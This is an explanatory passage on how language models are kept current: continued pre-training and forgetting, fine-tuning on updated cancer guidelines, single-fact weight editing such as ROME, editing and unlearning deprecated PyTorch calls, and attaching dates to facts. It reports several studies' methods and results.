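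In continued pre-training, the developer keeps training the existing model to predict the next token, but on newer text. This is much cheaper than training a new model from scratch, but it can damage knowledge that is still valid. The same weights contribute to many facts, and training on this month's text adjusts them only to reduce the loss on that text. If the text never mentions Roman history, nothing prevents an adjustment from making the model worse at Roman history. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. The usual remedy is replay, or mixing old text in with the new.

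Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, measured how much less training a model needs when it is updated rather than retrained from scratch, and how much updating damages it. They divided Common Crawl into 114 monthly collections, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from the first month and then on about 2.9 billion from each later month, for a total of 440 billion. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, roughly one every two years, each on text from all the months up to that date. Together, the seven needed 1,160 billion tokens, about 2.6 times as many.

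The table shows the average loss on held-out web pages, relative to the last of the seven models. Lower is better.

| Training | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued, new text only | +0.082 | −0.011 | +0.145 |
| Continued, half old text, shrinking adjustments | −0.002 | +0.016 | +0.154 |
| Seven models from scratch | −0.003 | +0.037 | +0.163 |

When updated with new text only, the model did best on the current month, but its loss on earlier months was 0.082 higher than the reference model's, which makes its perplexity about 8.5% higher. Combining replay with progressively smaller weight adjustments over the years removed that gap.

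Continued pre-training is worthwhile mainly for a developer who wants frequent updates, because the saving depends on how many models are needed. The last of the seven models trained on only 220 billion tokens, so a developer who wanted a single model in July 2024 could have trained it from scratch on half as many tokens as the continued run used. When Li and colleagues limited the continued run to 220 billion tokens, it did worse than the seven models on both earlier and current months. The seven were also up to two years old when tested on a "current" month.

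Replay also made the model worse on some subjects. On documentation for PyTorch, a machine-learning library released in 2016, replay raised the loss for the matching period from −0.002 to 0.070, because much of the old text predated the library. On documentation for the much older NumPy, replay reduced the loss from 0.070 to 0.039, and retraining from scratch reduced it to 0.008.

### Does newer text teach a model new facts?

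*TiC-LM* measures how well models predict text, which doesn't show whether they answer questions correctly. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested six open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about the news. They first trained each model on about 6 billion tokens of educational web pages collected after its cutoff, at most 0.3% as much text as its original pre-training used.

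The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1, using F1 averaged over the possible answers. Five of the six models improved on events after the cutoff. The average gain was 0.043 on those events and 0.027 on earlier ones. Every model's average across thirteen general tests stayed within 0.01 of the original.

These averages conceal many losses on individual questions. On true-or-false questions about events after the cutoff, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 corrected 25.3% of its answers but spoiled 13.1%. Across 191 comparisons, the best-fitting line was

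*answers lost = 0.6 × answers gained + 2.5*,

with both measured as percentages of the questions. A model that gains 20 points therefore loses about 14.5, for a net gain of 5.5, and a gain of less than about 6 points doesn't cover the losses. Some of this is chance, since a model that is guessing "true" or "false" may switch its guess after any change to its weights. On multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses are rarer, the same model gained 11.8 points and lost 6.0.

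The evidence that the models learned new facts is weaker than the 0.043 suggests. Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions from pages published after the new training text ended, and the models gained 0.028 on those. They take this as evidence that the models had not simply memorised pages. But a model can't learn news from text written before it happened, so some of the gain may come from becoming better at answering such questions. If that accounts for 0.028, only 0.015 is left for new facts. (The calculation is rough, because a later page can also mention older events.)

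The models forgot little even though the researchers didn't deliberately add old text. About 60% to 70% of the web addresses in each crawl had appeared in earlier crawls, so the new text already contained a lot of replay. The monthly collections in *TiC-LM* overlap too, but that model went through 113 rounds of further training, and its forgetting built up over years.

A variant called LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. With large enough matrices, it matched the results of ordinary continued pre-training and used less memory, but took just as long. The developer can also remove the matrices if an update goes wrong. OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 later went through post-training, and both kept their gains after training on sample conversations. Further training on preferred replies then increased the gains in OLMo 2 and slightly reduced them in Llama 3.1.

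### Training on corrected answers

A developer with a list of known changes can fine-tune the model on questions and answers about only those changes. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, using American cancer guidelines and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They asked the model whether each current recommendation was correct. For each one it marked incorrect, they recorded the answer it gave instead and its explanation of the difference. Another language model turned these contrasts into training questions about patients.

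The most successful format gave the model several similar patients and one shared list of answers, so it had to learn which details called for which treatment. Accuracy at cancer staging (classifying how far a cancer has developed) rose from 57.6% to 64.8% on 1,992 cases. The score on a test based on clinicians' chats rose slightly, from 0.247 to 0.263. Two methods that edit selected facts lowered the chat score to below 0.1.

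The "old" answers came from the model, and some may be mistakes that no guideline ever contained, so this isn't the same as training on old and new guidance together. All four question formats included these rejected answers, and the other three reached 61.5% to 62.7%. The experiment therefore shows that the arrangement matters, but not how much the contrast adds to training on the current answer alone.

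Only about 50 of the 1,992 cases would receive a different stage if an earlier rule still applied. On those, accuracy rose from 56% to 62%, a difference of three cases. Most of the improvement came from the model getting better at staging cancer, which is useful but doesn't require it to have given up an outdated rule. On an older set of lung cancer questions, the model's score fell from 32.7% to 23.2%. Only 43.8% of those questions still agree with the current guideline, so the score could even have fallen because the model learned the newer rules.

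### Editing a single fact

Weight editing, which van Adrichem and colleagues used to shift a model's year, can also target a single fact. One method, ROME, treats a layer of the network as a lookup table. Let *W* be the layer's matrix of weights, and let *k* be the list of numbers that reaches it when the model processes "the governor of Pennsylvania". The layer's output, *Wk*, leads to "Wolf". To obtain a different output *v*, which leads to "Shapiro", the method replaces *W* with

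*W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk)*,

where *u* is a list of numbers that determines which inputs the edit affects. Multiplying by *k* gives *W′k = v*, as intended. For any other input *q*, the output changes by *(v − Wk)* times *uᵀq/uᵀk*. If that ratio is zero, nothing happens, but if it is 0.1, the output receives a tenth of the change meant for Pennsylvania. An edit can therefore damage facts whose inputs overlap with the target's.

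*Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten model-editing methods on deprecated calls such as `torch.svd`, which PyTorch users should now write as `torch.linalg.svd`. The researchers gave three small coding models unfinished programs and, for each model, kept those it completed with the old call in all three attempts. After each edit, they tested the model on the same program, a reworded version, a different program that needed the same call, and unrelated programs.

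ROME produced the new call in at most 2% of the original programs, perhaps because code has no clear subject like "Pennsylvania". Another method, GRACE, which stores corrections in a separate memory, succeeded on 98% of the original programs in Qwen2.5-Coder but only 6% of the reworded ones. The researchers' own method, AdaLoRA-L, performed best overall. It trains small added matrices only in the layers most relevant to the function.

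| Test of AdaLoRA-L | Qwen2.5-Coder | CodeGemma | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| New call, original program | 98.2% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| New call, reworded program | 90.8% | 81.8% | 93.0% |
| New call, different program | 74.3% | 84.3% | 75.3% |
| Same call as before, unrelated program | 88.1% | 85.8% | 80.0% |
| Same call as before, unrelated program, no edit | 99.3% | 99.5% | 86.4% |

An edit took 3.8 seconds on average. The last row is below 100% because the models' outputs varied between runs, so the damage to unrelated programs was about 6 to 14 percentage points.

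The scores for the new call measure only whether the function's name is correct. In different programs, the whole line matched the original programmer's in 10% to 21% of cases. A line can differ from the original and still work, but getting the name right isn't always enough to make the program work. For example, the old function returns a matrix called V, while the new one returns its conjugate transpose. Later lines that use the matrix therefore have to change too, but Lin and colleagues tested only one line at a time.

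### What else changes with a new governor?

Facts about people depend on one another in a similar way. If someone edits Llama-2 to replace Tom Wolf with Josh Shapiro as governor of Pennsylvania, as of late January 2023, several of the model's other answers have to change too, while some must stay the same.

| Question | Before the handover | After the handover |
|---|---|---|
| What office does Tom Wolf hold? | Governor | None (former governor) |
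| What office does Josh Shapiro hold? | Attorney general | Governor |
| Who is attorney general? | Josh Shapiro | Michelle Henry |
| Who is lieutenant governor? | John Fetterman | Austin Davis |
| Who runs the Department of State? | Leigh Chapman | Al Schmidt |
| Who was governor in 2020? | Tom Wolf | Tom Wolf |
| Which party is the governor from? | Democratic | Democratic |

A model could work out from the edit that Wolf is now a former governor and that Shapiro has left his previous post, but not that Michelle Henry became attorney general. The edit doesn't contain her name, and each new name requires another edit.

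Lin and colleagues didn't test such consequences. Continued pre-training should handle them better in principle, since newspapers that report a new governor also report the new appointments.

Making many edits can also ruin a model. When Liu, He and colleagues (2026) used AdaLoRA-L on a larger scale in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, scores on a general programming test fell by about 90% on average. DeepSeek-Coder's score fell from 57.3% to zero. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, its score on the same test had barely changed, from 29.9% to 29.3%. Three researchers worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the difference. The starting scores differ, so the test conditions weren't the same, but that can't explain a fall to zero.

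### Unlearning an old call

Unlearning makes an unwanted answer less likely without specifying a replacement. Liu and colleagues prefer it for code because a program can often continue in several ways. For example, a programmer checking whether an object is near its goal might replace a deprecated distance function with its official successor or compare the coordinates directly.

Of the eight methods they tested, the best compromise was gradient difference, which trains the model to minimise

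*loss on completions to keep − loss on completions to forget*.

The minus sign reverses ordinary training on the old calls, so the model becomes less likely to produce them. The completions to keep are ones the same model had already produced without using the old call. They restrain the training, and this is necessary because the loss on an unwanted completion can grow without limit as its probability approaches zero.

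The three models used the old call in 28% to 34% of completions before unlearning and in 2% to 5% afterwards. The results were almost the same for programs the researchers had left out of the training. Scores on the general programming test changed by less than one percentage point. In unrelated programs, the models kept their original function 95%, 85% and 76% of the time. Unlearning took about eight hours on average on one graphics processor.

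Training the models on random labels, a harsher method, reduced old calls to below 0.4% but also lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's score on the programming test from 51.8% to 0.6%.

With gradient difference, the official replacement became much more common only in Qwen2.5-Coder, where it rose from 20% to 35% of completions. In the other two models, it rose by less than four percentage points, and they often used something else instead. The researchers compared function names and text but didn't run these programs, so it isn't clear how many of them would work.

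Unlearning was also least effective for calls deprecated after a model's training cutoff. StarCoder2 still used those in 16.0% of completions, compared with 3.5% for calls deprecated earlier, and DeepSeek-Coder in 12.2% compared with 1.7%. The comparison covers only three functions for one model and seven for the other, but it fits the distinction between the two causes of stale answers. When a deprecation came before the cutoff, the training text probably contained the replacement, so the model only has to choose it more often. Lin and colleagues' edits also mostly concerned such cases, so neither experiment provides much evidence about teaching a model a replacement it has never seen.

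### Erasing old facts or dating them

An old answer is still correct for some questions. Wolf is still the right answer to who was governor in 2019. A programmer whose project depends on PyTorch 1.7 needs `torch.svd`, because `torch.linalg.svd` arrived in version 1.8. A court judging a doctor's decision from 2021 needs the guideline that applied then. In Liu and colleagues' test, the prompt doesn't specify a version and every old call counts as a failure, so a model that had become useless for PyTorch 1.7 could get a perfect score.

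The alternative is to keep the old fact and attach a date to it. For the company with 900 pages about its former chief executive and 100 about the new one, removing the 900 pages would make the model give the current name, but it would lose the information about who ran the company for the previous nine years. If each page instead carried the date it was written, the model could learn to give the old name for those years and the new name for the most recent one. The 900 pages would no longer outweigh the 100, because the two sets would be evidence about different years.

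Li and colleagues suggest adding dates to training documents, but leave it for future work. This would be difficult because Common Crawl records when it copied a page, which may be years after the page was written, so an article from 2015 could be dated 2024. A page written in 2026 may also be about 2019. But even without dates on its training documents, a model can store both old and new answers. Hossain and colleagues found that including a date in the question led the model to name the newer officeholder.

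Erasing makes more sense for a statement that was never true, such as a misprinted drug dose, because no date would make it correct. It is also defensible in a coding tool that only writes for the newest version of a library, though even there a developer could leave the weights alone and use a filter. Lin and colleagues tested a filter that replaces old calls in the output and has the model continue from there. It produced the right function name in about 97% of the different programs and left unrelated ones almost unchanged, but it took about twice as long as the edited model.

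A developer can turn such a filter off for a project that uses an old library. Unlearning can also be turned off if the changes sit in removable LoRA matrices, as they could in Liu and colleagues' set-up. Either way, the software needs the project's library version to choose the right setting. It can also put that version in the prompt, where a model that can still produce both calls could use it to choose between them.
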